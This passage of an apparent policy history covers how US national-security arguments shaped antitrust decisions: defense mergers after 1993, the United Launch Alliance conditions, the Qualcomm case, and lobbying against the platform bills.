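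Federal regulators were deciding closely related questions at the same time. In 1983 the FCC was working out how to shift costs from long-distance callers to local subscribers, and one of its commissioners, Joseph Fogarty, complained that "government bodies are still contending with one another." Greene could not make rules for the whole industry, because the decree bound only the Bell companies, not the independent telephone companies. The Pentagon had sought a law imposing emergency duties on every carrier, but Congress had not passed one by the time of the breakup.

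The restrictions on the regional companies required the most continuing attention. To enter a forbidden business, a company had to show Greene that there was "no substantial possibility" it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there. This protected rivals, but it also meant that one judge decided which new businesses much of the telephone industry could enter as technology changed. In July 1994 four of the seven companies asked him to cancel the entire decree.

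Congress ended the arrangement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996), dated April 11, terminated the decree as of February 8, more than thirteen years after Greene had signed it. Greene dismissed the remaining motions as moot, except for a dispute over an AT&T patent. MCI had brought that dispute to him in December 1992, and he moved it to another case. He kept jurisdiction over anything the companies had done before February 8.

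## Defense mergers from 1993 to 2026

In 1953 and 1981 the Defense Department tried to prevent the breakup of AT&T. In 1993 it went further, asking its suppliers to merge and offering to cover part of the cost.

### The 1993 dinner

At a dinner for 20 to 25 industry executives, Secretary of Defense Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, encouraged defense companies to combine. The Cold War was over and the defense budget was shrinking. Perry showed a graph with more companies on it than the Pentagon could afford and predicted that some would fail. Norm Augustine, then the head of Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) recounts the dinner and disputes much of what people have since blamed on it.

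Perry said the department would not choose the mergers but would reimburse some of the restructuring costs. The Pentagon often based weapons prices on the contractor's own costs, so most of the savings from closing a plant would go to the government through lower prices. A company that could spend $100 million to close a plant and save $50 million a year therefore had little reason to do it unless it could bill the government for the $100 million too. Restructuring usually meant job cuts, and critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs." Congress later made the department certify, in most cases, that it expected to save at least twice what it paid.

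The economic case for merging was strong in some markets. If two factories each cost $400 million a year to keep open, and the Pentagon buys 40 aircraft a year between them, every aircraft carries $20 million of factory costs. Closing one factory cuts that to $10 million. The government gains if the surviving company, with no rival left, adds less than $10 million to the price. In 1993 aircraft purchases were falling quickly. Defense spending had dropped 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, and the first full budget under President Clinton cut it by almost 8 percent more after inflation.

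The industry would probably have consolidated without the dinner. A Pentagon official, Donald Yockey, had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Mullins cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, while the budget was still high. The economists Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the 1990s mergers would have happened with or without the Pentagon's approval, and Nayantara Hensel found that they tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked defense spending. However, a 2018 consulting study found $10–11 billion of defense mergers a year when budgets were falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year in the growth years after the September 11 attacks.

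Even on Mullins's account, the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and spared some of them warranted antitrust challenges. In return, the companies made no commitments that a court could enforce. The 1956 consent decree, by contrast, let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents.

### From 51 companies to five

People who write about the dinner usually say it shrank the industry from 51 prime contractors to 5. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) repeats the figure, which comes from a federal commission's 2002 report on the aerospace industry. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

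The department's own counts by type of weapon give a more useful picture:

| Weapon type | US contractors in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The decline was steep, and in missiles and aircraft it was over by 1998. But the same list of current prime contractors includes Huntington Ingalls, Oshkosh, AM General, General Motors and Bell Textron, so more than five companies remain. The five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, which left more than two-thirds for other companies. The counts are also flawed. For launch vehicles in 2020, the department listed Boeing and Lockheed Martin as two suppliers, although they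 had sold government launches through one joint venture since 2006. It left out SpaceX, perhaps because SpaceX reuses part of its rocket.

Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) questions how much such counts reveal about competition. The department also tracks the share of contract dollars it awards after at least two companies have made offers. That share averaged 54.2 percent over ten years and was 50.1 percent in 2020. For major weapons and equipment, it is usually between 15 and 40 percent. Some of this lack of competition is unavoidable, because once the Pentagon has chosen a fighter, only its manufacturer can readily supply the upgrades.

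### How the Defense Department's view reaches the antitrust agencies

The Defense Department cannot block a merger under the antitrust laws. Under its Directive 5000.62, it makes its own assessment of how a deal would affect competition, national security and the industrial base, then sends a recommendation to the agency leading the review, either the Justice Department or the FTC. The Office of Industrial Policy was the main adviser on these reviews within the Pentagon, according to Higbee, Petkoski and colleagues (2019).

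In merger reviews, the Defense Department is both a customer, which can describe how rivalry between two bidders affected their offers, and the authority on what the military needs. Ordinary antitrust analysis has room for the customer's evidence. An OECD paper on security and competition law (OECD 2026) similarly distinguishes security concerns that enforcers can express as effects on competition from those that governments or specialized bodies should assess. Defense mergers often raise both kinds of concern, since losing a second missile supplier tends to raise prices and also leaves the military without a backup if the remaining factory burns down.

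In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon was assessing about 40 of an estimated 400 defense industry mergers a year. The office also found that the Pentagon rarely checked later whether the risks it had identified came about.

### Mergers the government opposed

Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman in 1997. The Pentagon had welcomed such deals for several years, but it supported the Justice Department when the department sued to block this one in March 1998. Lockheed built aircraft and other large systems, and Northrop made radars and electronic equipment that Lockheed's competitors also needed. The merger would have removed a direct competitor in some products and given Lockheed control of its rivals' supply of parts in others. The companies abandoned the merger in July, before the trial.

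General Dynamics tried to buy Newport News Shipbuilding in 2001. The two companies were the Navy's only builders of nuclear submarines, and General Dynamics argued, much as Perry had in 1993, that a single owner could save the Navy money by sharing overhead. The two yards were already building the Navy's new attack submarines together rather than competing on price, but the merger would have left the Navy without a second independent designer and builder for the next submarine. Northrop had made a rival offer for Newport News, so the Pentagon could get a financially stronger shipyard without accepting a monopoly. The Pentagon recommended against General Dynamics's bid, the Justice Department sued to block it in October, and Northrop bought the yard.

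Lockheed's $4.4 billion offer for Aerojet Rocketdyne, announced in 2020, was mainly a vertical merger, between a company and its supplier. Aerojet made rocket engines for missiles, including those of Lockheed's competitors. The FTC sued in January 2022, fearing that Lockheed would deny competitors engines or learn their plans, and Lockheed dropped the deal the next month. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, cited the case in questioning the Biden administration's approach. It put more weight on barriers to new companies, such as the billions of dollars needed for a submarine yard and the expertise needed to deal with the Pentagon's contracting rules. Those barriers also make it more important to protect existing suppliers. L3Harris, a defense electronics company that did not build competing missiles, bought Aerojet in 2023 without a challenge.

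In the 1998 and 2001 cases, the Pentagon's advice was consistent with the antitrust case. An antitrust agency faces a harder decision when it expects a merger to cause serious harm but the Pentagon wants it to proceed.

### United Launch Alliance

Boeing and Lockheed were the only companies launching the government's medium and heavy satellites, Boeing on its Delta rockets and Lockheed on the Atlas V. On May 2, 2005, they agreed to combine the two rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The FTC said in its analysis (Federal Register, 2006) that the venture would create a monopoly.

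A presidential directive required "assured access to space," which officials took to mean at least two kinds of rocket. To keep both available, the Defense Department was already paying Boeing's and Lockheed's fixed costs, plus only the additional cost of each launch, under contracts that ran through 2011. The companies were therefore not competing on price. The FTC still expected the merger to do harm. It would end their competition on reliability and capability for launches more than two years away, and price competition might otherwise have returned after 2011. The government would also lose the option of holding a contest and keeping only the better rocket.

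The Defense Department made the national security case for combining Boeing's and Lockheed's rocket launch businesses, and its acquisition chief, Kenneth Krieg, wrote to the FTC's chairman in August 2006. The department argued that a single workforce would make fewer mistakes because it would assemble and launch more rockets a year than either company could alone. Each company's rockets would also benefit from the other's technology. One failed launch could destroy a vital satellite and halt other missions while engineers looked for the cause. The argument is plausible, but the FTC's analysis includes no estimate of how much safer launches would become. The FTC gave the department's position "a great deal of weight" and did not try to restore competition between the two companies.

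The settlement addressed only the harms that the Pentagon considered unnecessary for achieving the security benefit. The department's contracts would limit ULA's profits on launches, so ULA might use its monopoly to help its owners in the satellite business, where prices were unregulated. The FTC relied on rules to address this concern, whereas William Baxter had responded to the same concern about AT&T's local telephone companies by breaking up AT&T.

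The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) set these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Other satellite makers | ULA had to serve Northrop and other makers of government satellites on the same terms as Boeing and Lockheed, with a separate support team for each bidder and no exclusive agreements. |
| Other rocket companies | When Boeing or Lockheed sold the government a satellite with its launch included, it had to give ULA's competitors equal information and consideration. |
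| Confidential information | ULA could not give its owners another satellite maker's secrets, and they could not give ULA another rocket company's secrets. Exceptions covered some directors, accountants and engineers, who had to stay off the competing bid for at least a year. |
| Separation | ULA needed its own premises and employee badges within three months and its own computer networks within two years. |
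| The joint venture agreement | Boeing and Lockheed had to notify a compliance officer before changing it, and the officer could object if a change threatened their support for ULA. |
| Training and reports | The companies had to train staff every year and report to the FTC and the Defense Department's general counsel. |

The secretary of defense appointed the compliance officer, who had to be a government employee. Boeing, Lockheed and ULA could not object to the choice. The officer could interview their staff on three days' notice, inspect documents and buildings, and hire outside help at the companies' expense. ULA needed the officer's approval before it signed an agreement to work with a satellite maker on a bid. Boeing and Lockheed needed approval of their criteria for selecting a rocket, and again before they selected ULA. If the officer refused, the secretary of the Air Force decided,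 normally within ten business days. The companies could not bill the Pentagon for the monitoring. No judge reviewed the settlement, because the Tunney Act does not cover the FTC's orders.

Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted for it reluctantly. She wrote that if she had considered only competition, she would have voted to challenge the merger. But she lacked the expertise to second-guess the Pentagon on security, and she expected a judge to give the Pentagon's views weight if the FTC sued over its objections. She was left to choose between weak conditions and none, the same comparison Judge Pitts later made in the HPE case. Harbour was "somewhat unsettled" that an independent commission was handing so much of its authority to an executive department.

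The arrangement made some sense, because the Pentagon understood rockets better than the FTC did and, as the buyer, had good reason to protect Northrop. But the Pentagon had also asked for the monopoly, and would have had to admit a mistake if the conditions failed. By 2016 the compliance officer was the director of the staff that supported the Pentagon's principal space adviser, according to a U.S. Air Force notice inviting comments on compliance.

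Both groups the conditions were meant to protect had doubts. Northrop told the FTC that the order would not fully protect its confidential information, and the FTC (2007) acknowledged this concern in its reply the day it made the order final. In *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006), SpaceX, then a four-year-old company that had yet to reach orbit, objected to combining the two rocket businesses at all. The FTC had considered SpaceX as a possible competitor but thought the timing of its entry and the reliability of its rockets were too uncertain to count on.

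### Launch prices before and after SpaceX

None of the conditions limited what ULA could charge. The FTC left that to the Defense Department as the buyer, and the department struggled to control prices. In 2011 the GAO warned that the Pentagon was preparing to buy rockets in bulk without enough information about what they should cost. The next year the launch program exceeded a statutory limit on cost growth by so much that the Pentagon had to justify continuing it to Congress. The monopoly was one reason. Another was that commercial customers had never bought as many of these rockets as planners had expected, so the government was paying more of the fixed costs.

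The Air Force went ahead with the bulk order in 2013, buying 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014, settled in January 2015, and won certification for its Falcon 9 rocket that May. In April 2016 it won the first launch the Air Force opened to competition, bidding $82.7 million to launch a navigation satellite. That was about 40 percent below the Air Force's estimate, and ULA did not bid. By the end of the year ULA had cut its prices steeply and was advertising a basic Atlas V launch for $109 million.

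Exact price comparisons are difficult because the Air Force had paid many of ULA's fixed costs under a separate contract, so the older launches had no single price. The gap has since narrowed. In April 2025 the military divided its next set of launches among SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. SpaceX received 28 missions worth about $5.9 billion, or roughly $210 million each, and ULA received 19 worth about $5.4 billion, or roughly $280 million each. Some of that difference reflects the kinds of mission each company received.

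The FTC's conditions probably had little to do with SpaceX's success. They protected a new rocket company only when Boeing or Lockheed chose the rocket, and the FTC described such purchases as occasional. SpaceX relied instead on private investors, NASA contracts and its lawsuit against the Air Force. Its largest obstacle was the government's 2013 order.

The reliability argument held up better, in that ULA did not lose a satellite in the ten years the order was in force. One launch in 2007 left its satellites in a lower orbit than planned. But the Atlas V had not failed before the merger either, and the Delta IV's only serious problem had come on a 2004 test flight of its largest version, so it is unclear how much the merger itself helped. The merger also left some security risks in place. The Atlas V used Russian engines, which became a political problem after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.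 By the time the order expired on May 1, 2017, the military had a second launch company again, which gave it a more independent backup than two rockets from the same supplier.

### Northrop Grumman and Orbital ATK

The FTC imposed similar conditions in 2018, when Northrop bought Orbital ATK, one of only two American makers of large solid rocket motors. Northrop also competed to build missiles that needed these motors. The FTC required it to supply motors to competing missile makers without discrimination, and to keep the competitors' confidential information away from its own missile teams. The Defense Department again appointed a compliance officer. The order runs for 20 years, twice as long as ULA's.

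Boeing and Northrop were competing to build a new intercontinental missile for the Air Force, but in July 2019 Boeing announced that it would not bid. Boeing complained that owning the rocket motor business gave Northrop an unfair advantage, and that Northrop had been slow to agree on terms for protecting Boeing's information. The FTC investigated whether Northrop had complied with the 2018 consent order that allowed it to buy the motor maker, Orbital ATK. This was the order's first big test. Northrop was the only bidder and won a $13.3 billion development contract in 2020. The missile, called Sentinel, has since run far over budget. Much of the overrun came from its launch facilities, so a second bidder might not have prevented it.

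Boeing may have had other reasons to withdraw, such as a poor chance of winning. Even so, the episode shows a weakness of orders like this one. A competitor must decide whether to spend heavily on a bid before it knows how the compliance officer will handle a dispute, and it can withdraw instead. A divestiture would have avoided the problem, but a separate motor company might have struggled to survive on the few orders the Pentagon could offer.

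### Evidence on cost and competition

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) examined Defense Department contracts from 1985 to 2001 and found less competition but no clear increase in costs after the mergers of the 1990s. Four mergers account for most of the consolidation in those years: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft.

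Their study, like the one on Bell's patents, uses a difference-in-differences comparison. This works because each merger affected some products much more than others. For example, if both companies had sold the Pentagon a large share of its radars, their merger concentrated the radar market. If only one had sold trucks, the merger didn't change concentration in the truck market, so that market could serve as a control.

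For a merger of two companies with 10 percent of a market each, which adds 200 points to the concentration index, the study implies that:

- the share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving only one bid, rose by 7 percentage points
- the share in cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee, rose by 5 percentage points.

Federal officials discourage both practices because they see a higher risk of waste. Yet spending fell in the affected markets compared with others, and the Pentagon made fewer changes to contracts after signing them. The economists also compared the major weapon programs of merging companies with those of other companies. The mergers had a very small effect on costs, statistically indistinguishable from zero. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a large merger that regulators had blocked, which should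 have had no effect, and the results supported their findings.

Carril and Duggan think that the Pentagon's power as a buyer held prices down. It is often the only customer, and a contractor that overcharges on one program risks losing the next. That explanation is reasonable, but the Pentagon was also the main customer for launches, and prices there still fell sharply when a competitor appeared, which suggests that buyer power alone had not kept them low. Total spending is also an imperfect measure of cost, because it falls if the military buys less or accepts something worse.

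The data end in 2001, so they cannot show whether having fewer companies led to fewer new ideas in later decades. In 1998 it was also too early for the GAO to judge the long-term effects. It found that the number of suppliers had fallen in 10 of the 12 markets the Pentagon considered important, but saw little evidence so far that weapon programs had suffered. In its 2022 report, the Defense Department accepted that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and prices. It was more worried about losing innovation, the supply of critical parts and its dependence on a few companies, a concern that critics of the large technology platforms later borrowed.

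People also blame the mergers for the shortage of spare factory capacity that became obvious when the United States began sending missiles to Ukraine. Mullins thinks this is mostly wrong. The government had closed or sold many of its own ammunition plants long before 1993, and its contracts did not pay companies to keep idle production lines. The White House's *Strengthening the United States Defense Industrial Base* (2026) likewise points to low spending, noting that defense's share of the economy has halved since the 1980s. More competition would not have made companies more willing to maintain empty factories for free, but a market with more suppliers would at least have had more production lines to expand.

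### The government as a shareholder

In 2022 the Defense Department said that it would examine further mergers more closely and support the antitrust agencies when a deal threatened its interests. Since 2025 it has also tried to influence the industry by buying stakes in companies. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) reports that the department took 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare earth producer, for $400 million in mid-2025. It later announced stakes of 10 percent in Trilogy Metals and 40 percent in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc.

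In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest $1 billion in L3Harris's Missile Solutions unit, which includes much of the Aerojet business that Lockheed had tried to buy. The unit makes propulsion systems for the Patriot, Tomahawk and other missiles. The deal closed on April 23 (L3Harris 2026). The Pentagon received preferred stock that converts to common stock when the unit goes public, along with warrants to buy more. L3Harris planned to take the unit public in the second half of the year.

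L3Harris's chief executive said the deal would bring more competition to the industry, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's $1B stake to shake up defense industry, CEO says* (2026). The claim has some basis, since an independent motor maker with new factories could supply every missile company and would have no missile business of its own to favor. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, presented the stake as more than a subsidy, telling reporters, "We are not just writing a check" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon to invest $1B in L3Harris solid rocket motor spin off*, 2026).

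The stake also creates a conflict of interest, because the Pentagon awards contracts for which a company it partly owns competes. BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon to invest US$1 billion in L3Harris rocket motor business* (2026) predicted that L3Harris's rivals would raise the issue. Northrop and several newer companies also make solid rocket motors. If one of them tried to buy the L3Harris unit, or complained that the unit was shutting out competitors, the Defense Department would advise the antitrust agencies on a company that it partly owned. By contrast, the department that ULA's compliance officer worked for had no share in ULA's profits.

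The Pentagon's legal authority to make equity investments is also in dispute. At a hearing in March, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that the Defense Production Act does not explicitly mention such investments and called the legal basis "questionable" (Defense One, 2026). Press argues that the Pentagon has never stated its authority and that the likely justifications fail. In June a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the investments, an oversight board and regular briefings for Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

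A change of administration might not end the practice. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. The rules for judging security claims are also unsettled. In *National Security and Competition Policy*, published in November by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Surnow (2026) proposed a two-part test for the security effects of antitrust actions. The test would also help decide when security justifies looking beyond the usual consumer welfare standard, which focuses on harm to buyers.

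## Qualcomm, the technology platforms and the China argument, 2017 to 2024

Defense contractors had asked for leniency because of what they sold to the Pentagon. In the late 2010s, technology companies began to argue that the United States needed them intact to stay ahead of China. Companies that had never built a weapon could make this argument too. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified in the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

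Versions of this claim are much older. Laskai and Foster (2024) quote Theodore Roosevelt's warning in the 1912 election that a country that insisted on subdividing its industries would be "defeated in the world's markets." In the 1980s the feared rival was Japan, and Congress responded in 1984 by easing antitrust law for joint research. This let the Defense Department support Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. The companies could then cooperate without the government protecting any one company's monopoly.

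### Qualcomm's licenses

Qualcomm designs modem chips, which connect phones to the cellular network, and owns many patents that every phone must use to follow the cellular standards. Companies that contribute patented inventions to a standard usually promise, as Qualcomm did, to license them on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, because products that follow the standard can't avoid using those patents.

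The FTC sued Qualcomm on January 17, 2017, three days before President Trump took office, over the objection of Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen. It accused Qualcomm of refusing to license its patents to rival chipmakers and of signing exclusive supply deals with Apple. Its main complaint was the policy known as "no license, no chips." Qualcomm would not sell modem chips to a phone maker that had not signed a separate patent license. The phone maker then owed a royalty on every phone, even one with a rival's chip.

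The FTC argued that this worked as a tax on rivals. Suppose a modem chip costs $15 to make and Qualcomm's patents are worth $5 a phone. At a $5 royalty, a phone maker would pay at least $20 for a chip and a license, whoever made the chip. If fear of losing Qualcomm's chips makes the phone maker accept a $10 royalty, a rival's chip and the license together cost at least $25. Qualcomm can offer its own chip and license for $24 and still collect $9 more than the chip cost to make.

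Qualcomm replied that the royalty did not depend on whose chip was in the phone, and that phone makers, not chipmakers, paid it. But according to the FTC's *Opposition of the Federal Trade Commission to Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), some Qualcomm executives had written that the company's large share of the modem market supported its royalty rates.

Judge Lucy Koh, of the federal court in San Jose, tried the case in January 2019 and ruled for the FTC on May 21. Her injunction required Qualcomm to license rival chipmakers on fair terms, to stop making chip sales depend on licenses, and to renegotiate with customers who asked. It covered 5G, then the next generation of wireless technology, as well as the older kinds of chip in which she had found a monopoly.

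### The government against itself

The Justice Department had already asked Koh, in a May 2 filing, to hold a separate hearing on remedies if she ruled for the FTC. Makan Delrahim, the head of its Antitrust Division, took no part in the case. He had been a registered lobbyist for Qualcomm, as *DOJ Urges Caution If FTC's Qualcomm Case Brings Remedies* (2019) reported. David Cicilline, the chair of the House antitrust subcommittee, called the filing "troubling" in a letter to Delrahim, according to *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone As Trump Admin Turns On Case* (2019).

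Koh refused to suspend her order while Qualcomm appealed, so the company asked the appeals court to do so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), filed on July 16, supported the request. Most of the filing was about antitrust law, with the department arguing that high prices are legal and that companies rarely have a duty to help their rivals. The department attached sworn declarations from Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer.

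Lord first made the older claim, that Qualcomm held classified contracts, was the only supplier on some of them, and provided products for military radios and a vehicle-tracking system. She then argued that 5G standards would shape military technology for decades, that setting them was "a zero-sum game," and that China would fill any gap Qualcomm left. She feared espionage through Chinese equipment because Chinese law required companies to support the country's intelligence services. Everett added that the important decisions on 5G's advanced features would be made within two years.

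Both officials assumed that the injunction would cut Qualcomm's royalties, causing it to do less research and lose influence over the standards. Neither estimated how large these effects would be. The reasoning came from the 2018 fight over Broadcom's bid, when the government's foreign investment committee warned that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let China dominate 5G. The FTC pointed out that the committee had been assessing a buyer's plans, not the licensing practices that Koh had banned.

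The FTC also questioned whether lower royalties would mean less research. From 2015 to 2017 Qualcomm spent $16.2 billion on research and $25.63 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It could therefore have absorbed a large loss of royalties without cutting research, though its managers might still have done so if shareholders had pressed them to protect the dividend. The FTC added that if national security required a subsidy for Qualcomm, paid for by its rivals and consumers, only Congress could authorize one.

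Lord said the Pentagon did not mind which American company led in 5G, but none could replace Qualcomm in the short term. Koh had found that Qualcomm's conduct contributed to the exit of several competitors. If she was right, Qualcomm was indispensable partly because of the conduct the FTC was trying to stop. Intel, the main American alternative, had given up on 5G phone modems that April, hours after its customer Apple settled a separate dispute with Qualcomm and agreed to buy Qualcomm's chips. But Intel had struggled with its modem, so Qualcomm's licensing was at most one cause of Intel's exit.

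### The stay and the reversal

On August 23 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the disputed parts of the injunction in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019). The three judges first found serious doubt that antitrust law obliged Qualcomm to license its rivals. They also thought that Qualcomm could not easily undo new contracts if it won the appeal. They mentioned security only after that. A court usually assumes that a government agency represents the public interest, but the judges wrote that here "the government itself is divided." They cited the Defense and Energy Departments' fears without deciding whether they were justified. The legal doubts alone might have been enough to justify the suspension, but the departments' declarations made it easier to set aside the FTC's view of the public interest.

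A different panel unanimously reversed Koh's decision on August 11, 2020. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license rival chipmakers, and that if Qualcomm had broken its promise to the standards bodies, the remedy lay in contract or patent law. In the panel's view, the royalty did not harm competition among chipmakers because Qualcomm charged the same royalty whichever chip a phone contained. According to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020), the judges distinguished illegal anticompetitive behavior from legal "hypercompetitive" behavior. Phillips noted that they gave the security claims no weight. The full court declined to rehear the case in October, and the FTC did not take it to the Supreme Court.

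The stay did not require Qualcomm to maintain its research spending, keep supplying the Pentagon or stay active in the standards bodies in return, although Lord's argument depended on all three. AT&T had agreed to license its patents in 1956 to avoid being broken up, whereas in 2019 the Defense Department used the security argument to oppose a licensing order. The injunction's main terms never took lasting effect, so nobody could test whether they would have weakened American influence over 5G.

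### The campaign against the platform bills

Qualcomm could at least point to military contracts, but the largest consumer platforms had a weaker claim of that kind. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Project Maven, in which its AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and it also declined to bid for a large military cloud contract.

In June 2021, after a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills. Four were aimed at the largest platforms and would have restricted acquisitions, stopped a platform from favoring its own products, made it easier for users to switch to competing services, and in some cases forced a company to sell a business that competed with its platform's customers.

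On September 15, twelve former security officials wrote to House leaders, asking them to study the security effects before going further. They included former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta and former director of national intelligence Dan Coats. They argued that China was building up "national champion" companies and that breaking up American companies while Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba stayed whole would slow American innovation, according to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, publicized the letter that day on its blog, Project DISCO, in *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021).

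A second, more specific letter followed in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials*, Clapper, Harman, Johnson and colleagues (2022) credited the platforms with exposing Russian atrocities and stopping cyberattacks, and warned that giving all business users equal access would create "an open door for foreign adversaries." The seven signatories, including Panetta, Michael Morell and Frances Townsend, who had also signed the first letter, wanted the committees responsible for defense, intelligence and homeland security to review the legislation. This was a request for delay, as in 1942, but no serving secretary of defense signed it and it included no promise that the bills would return.

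According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Politico found that every signatory of the first letter had financial ties to major technology companies, through direct work or through organizations the companies funded. Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, acknowledged in a footnote to the second letter that his law firm represented companies with an interest in the bills. The firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), announced that he had helped draft the letter. Townsend was a leader of the national security advisory board at the American Edge Project, a Facebook-funded advocacy group.

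American Edge's early tax filing listed one donation, $4 million from Facebook. Facebook later gave the group another $34 million, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*, citing CNBC. *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the platforms, estimates that American Edge spent more than $5.4 million on advertising by December 2021, much of it about China. American Edge also gave $25,000 to the Lexington Institute, a defense think tank, which published a paper on the security value of the technology industry and disclosed the funding on the paper's last page.

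A third letter, also from 2022, had no such disclosure. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, wrote to congressional leaders with John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence, and Brian Cavanaugh, a former White House aide. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, used tax records to show that the CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The trade group also quoted O'Brien as though he were independent. Because the letters offered little evidence, members of Congress were relying on the signers' judgment and needed to know about the money to decide how far to trust it. The payments do not prove that O'Brien's warning was wrong or insincere.

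### What happened to the bills

In early 2022, despite the letters, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 votes to 6 and the Open App Markets Act by 20 to 2. The first would have barred the biggest platforms from favoring their own products, and the second would have made Apple and Google allow competing app stores. The Biden administration endorsed the first. But Senate leaders never brought either to a floor vote, and both died when that Congress ended in January 2023, as did the four House bills on platforms. The other two House bills, on merger fees and lawsuits by states, became law in December 2022.

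It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed. According to Fang, the CCIA spent $77 million in 2022, and the companies also made many other arguments, including ones about jobs and online hate speech. The security argument probably helped most with Republicans who disliked the platforms but worried about China. As with Qualcomm, the government received no concession from the companies in return for leaving them alone.

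Some security objections were about things the bills did not require. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (2022), by Michael Ellis and Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, examined the text. The main Senate bill excluded companies controlled by the Chinese government from its protections, and a platform could still impose security rules that applied equally to its own products. Apple argued that letting people install apps from outside its store would expose iPhones to attack, but it already allowed this on Macs. Ellis and Frederick accepted that courts and regulators would have to refine the security exceptions, so some risk remained. Ellis became deputy director of the CIA under Ratcliffe in 2025 and held that post when HPE took its case to the agency.

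### The argument for champions

The best argument for protecting large companies is that they can justify research spending that smaller ones can't. Suppose a project costs $3 billion and would raise a company's revenue by 5 percent at little extra cost. A company with $100 billion in revenue would gain $5 billion and go ahead, while one with $40 billion would gain only $2 billion and wouldn't. Splitting the larger company could therefore end projects that no successor would fund. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $31 billion on research in 2021. Laskai and Foster, who favor stronger antitrust enforcement, agree that the big technology companies are among the largest investors in research, attract talent from around the world and help turn new technology into military tools.

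Scale also has security benefits that research budgets do not measure. A company that runs email or cloud services for much of the world can detect an attack in one country and block it in others. Clapper and colleagues cited the companies' detection of threats from Russia and Belarus, which is probably the best direct evidence in the letters.

Another argument concerns China, which gives favored companies subsidies and cheap capital, and American antitrust law cannot break up Tencent. Lord's argument about standards makes the danger more urgent, because a country that falls behind for a few critical years may not catch up, whereas an antitrust case can usually wait. Panetta and Coats hold this view, as does Jon Bateman, whose 2019 warning about antitrust action Phillips cited. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies receive state support but much weaker evidence that particular antitrust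 measures would help them, and neither Lord nor the former officials estimated the effect.

China's own conduct complicates the argument. Its regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group in 2020, and in 2021 they were trying to break up the company's payments app, Alipay. Axios noted that the September letter did not mention the crackdown. Beijing still supported champions such as Huawei, but it evidently did not think that every large technology company needed protection.

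### The argument against champions

Critics on the left and right rejected the claim. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an anti-monopoly group, answered the first letter together with Public Citizen and three other organizations. Ken Buck, the senior Republican on Cicilline's subcommittee, supported the bills. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2021 that American technological leadership had to be "built on competition, not on concentration," but some other administration officials objected on security grounds to a similar European law.

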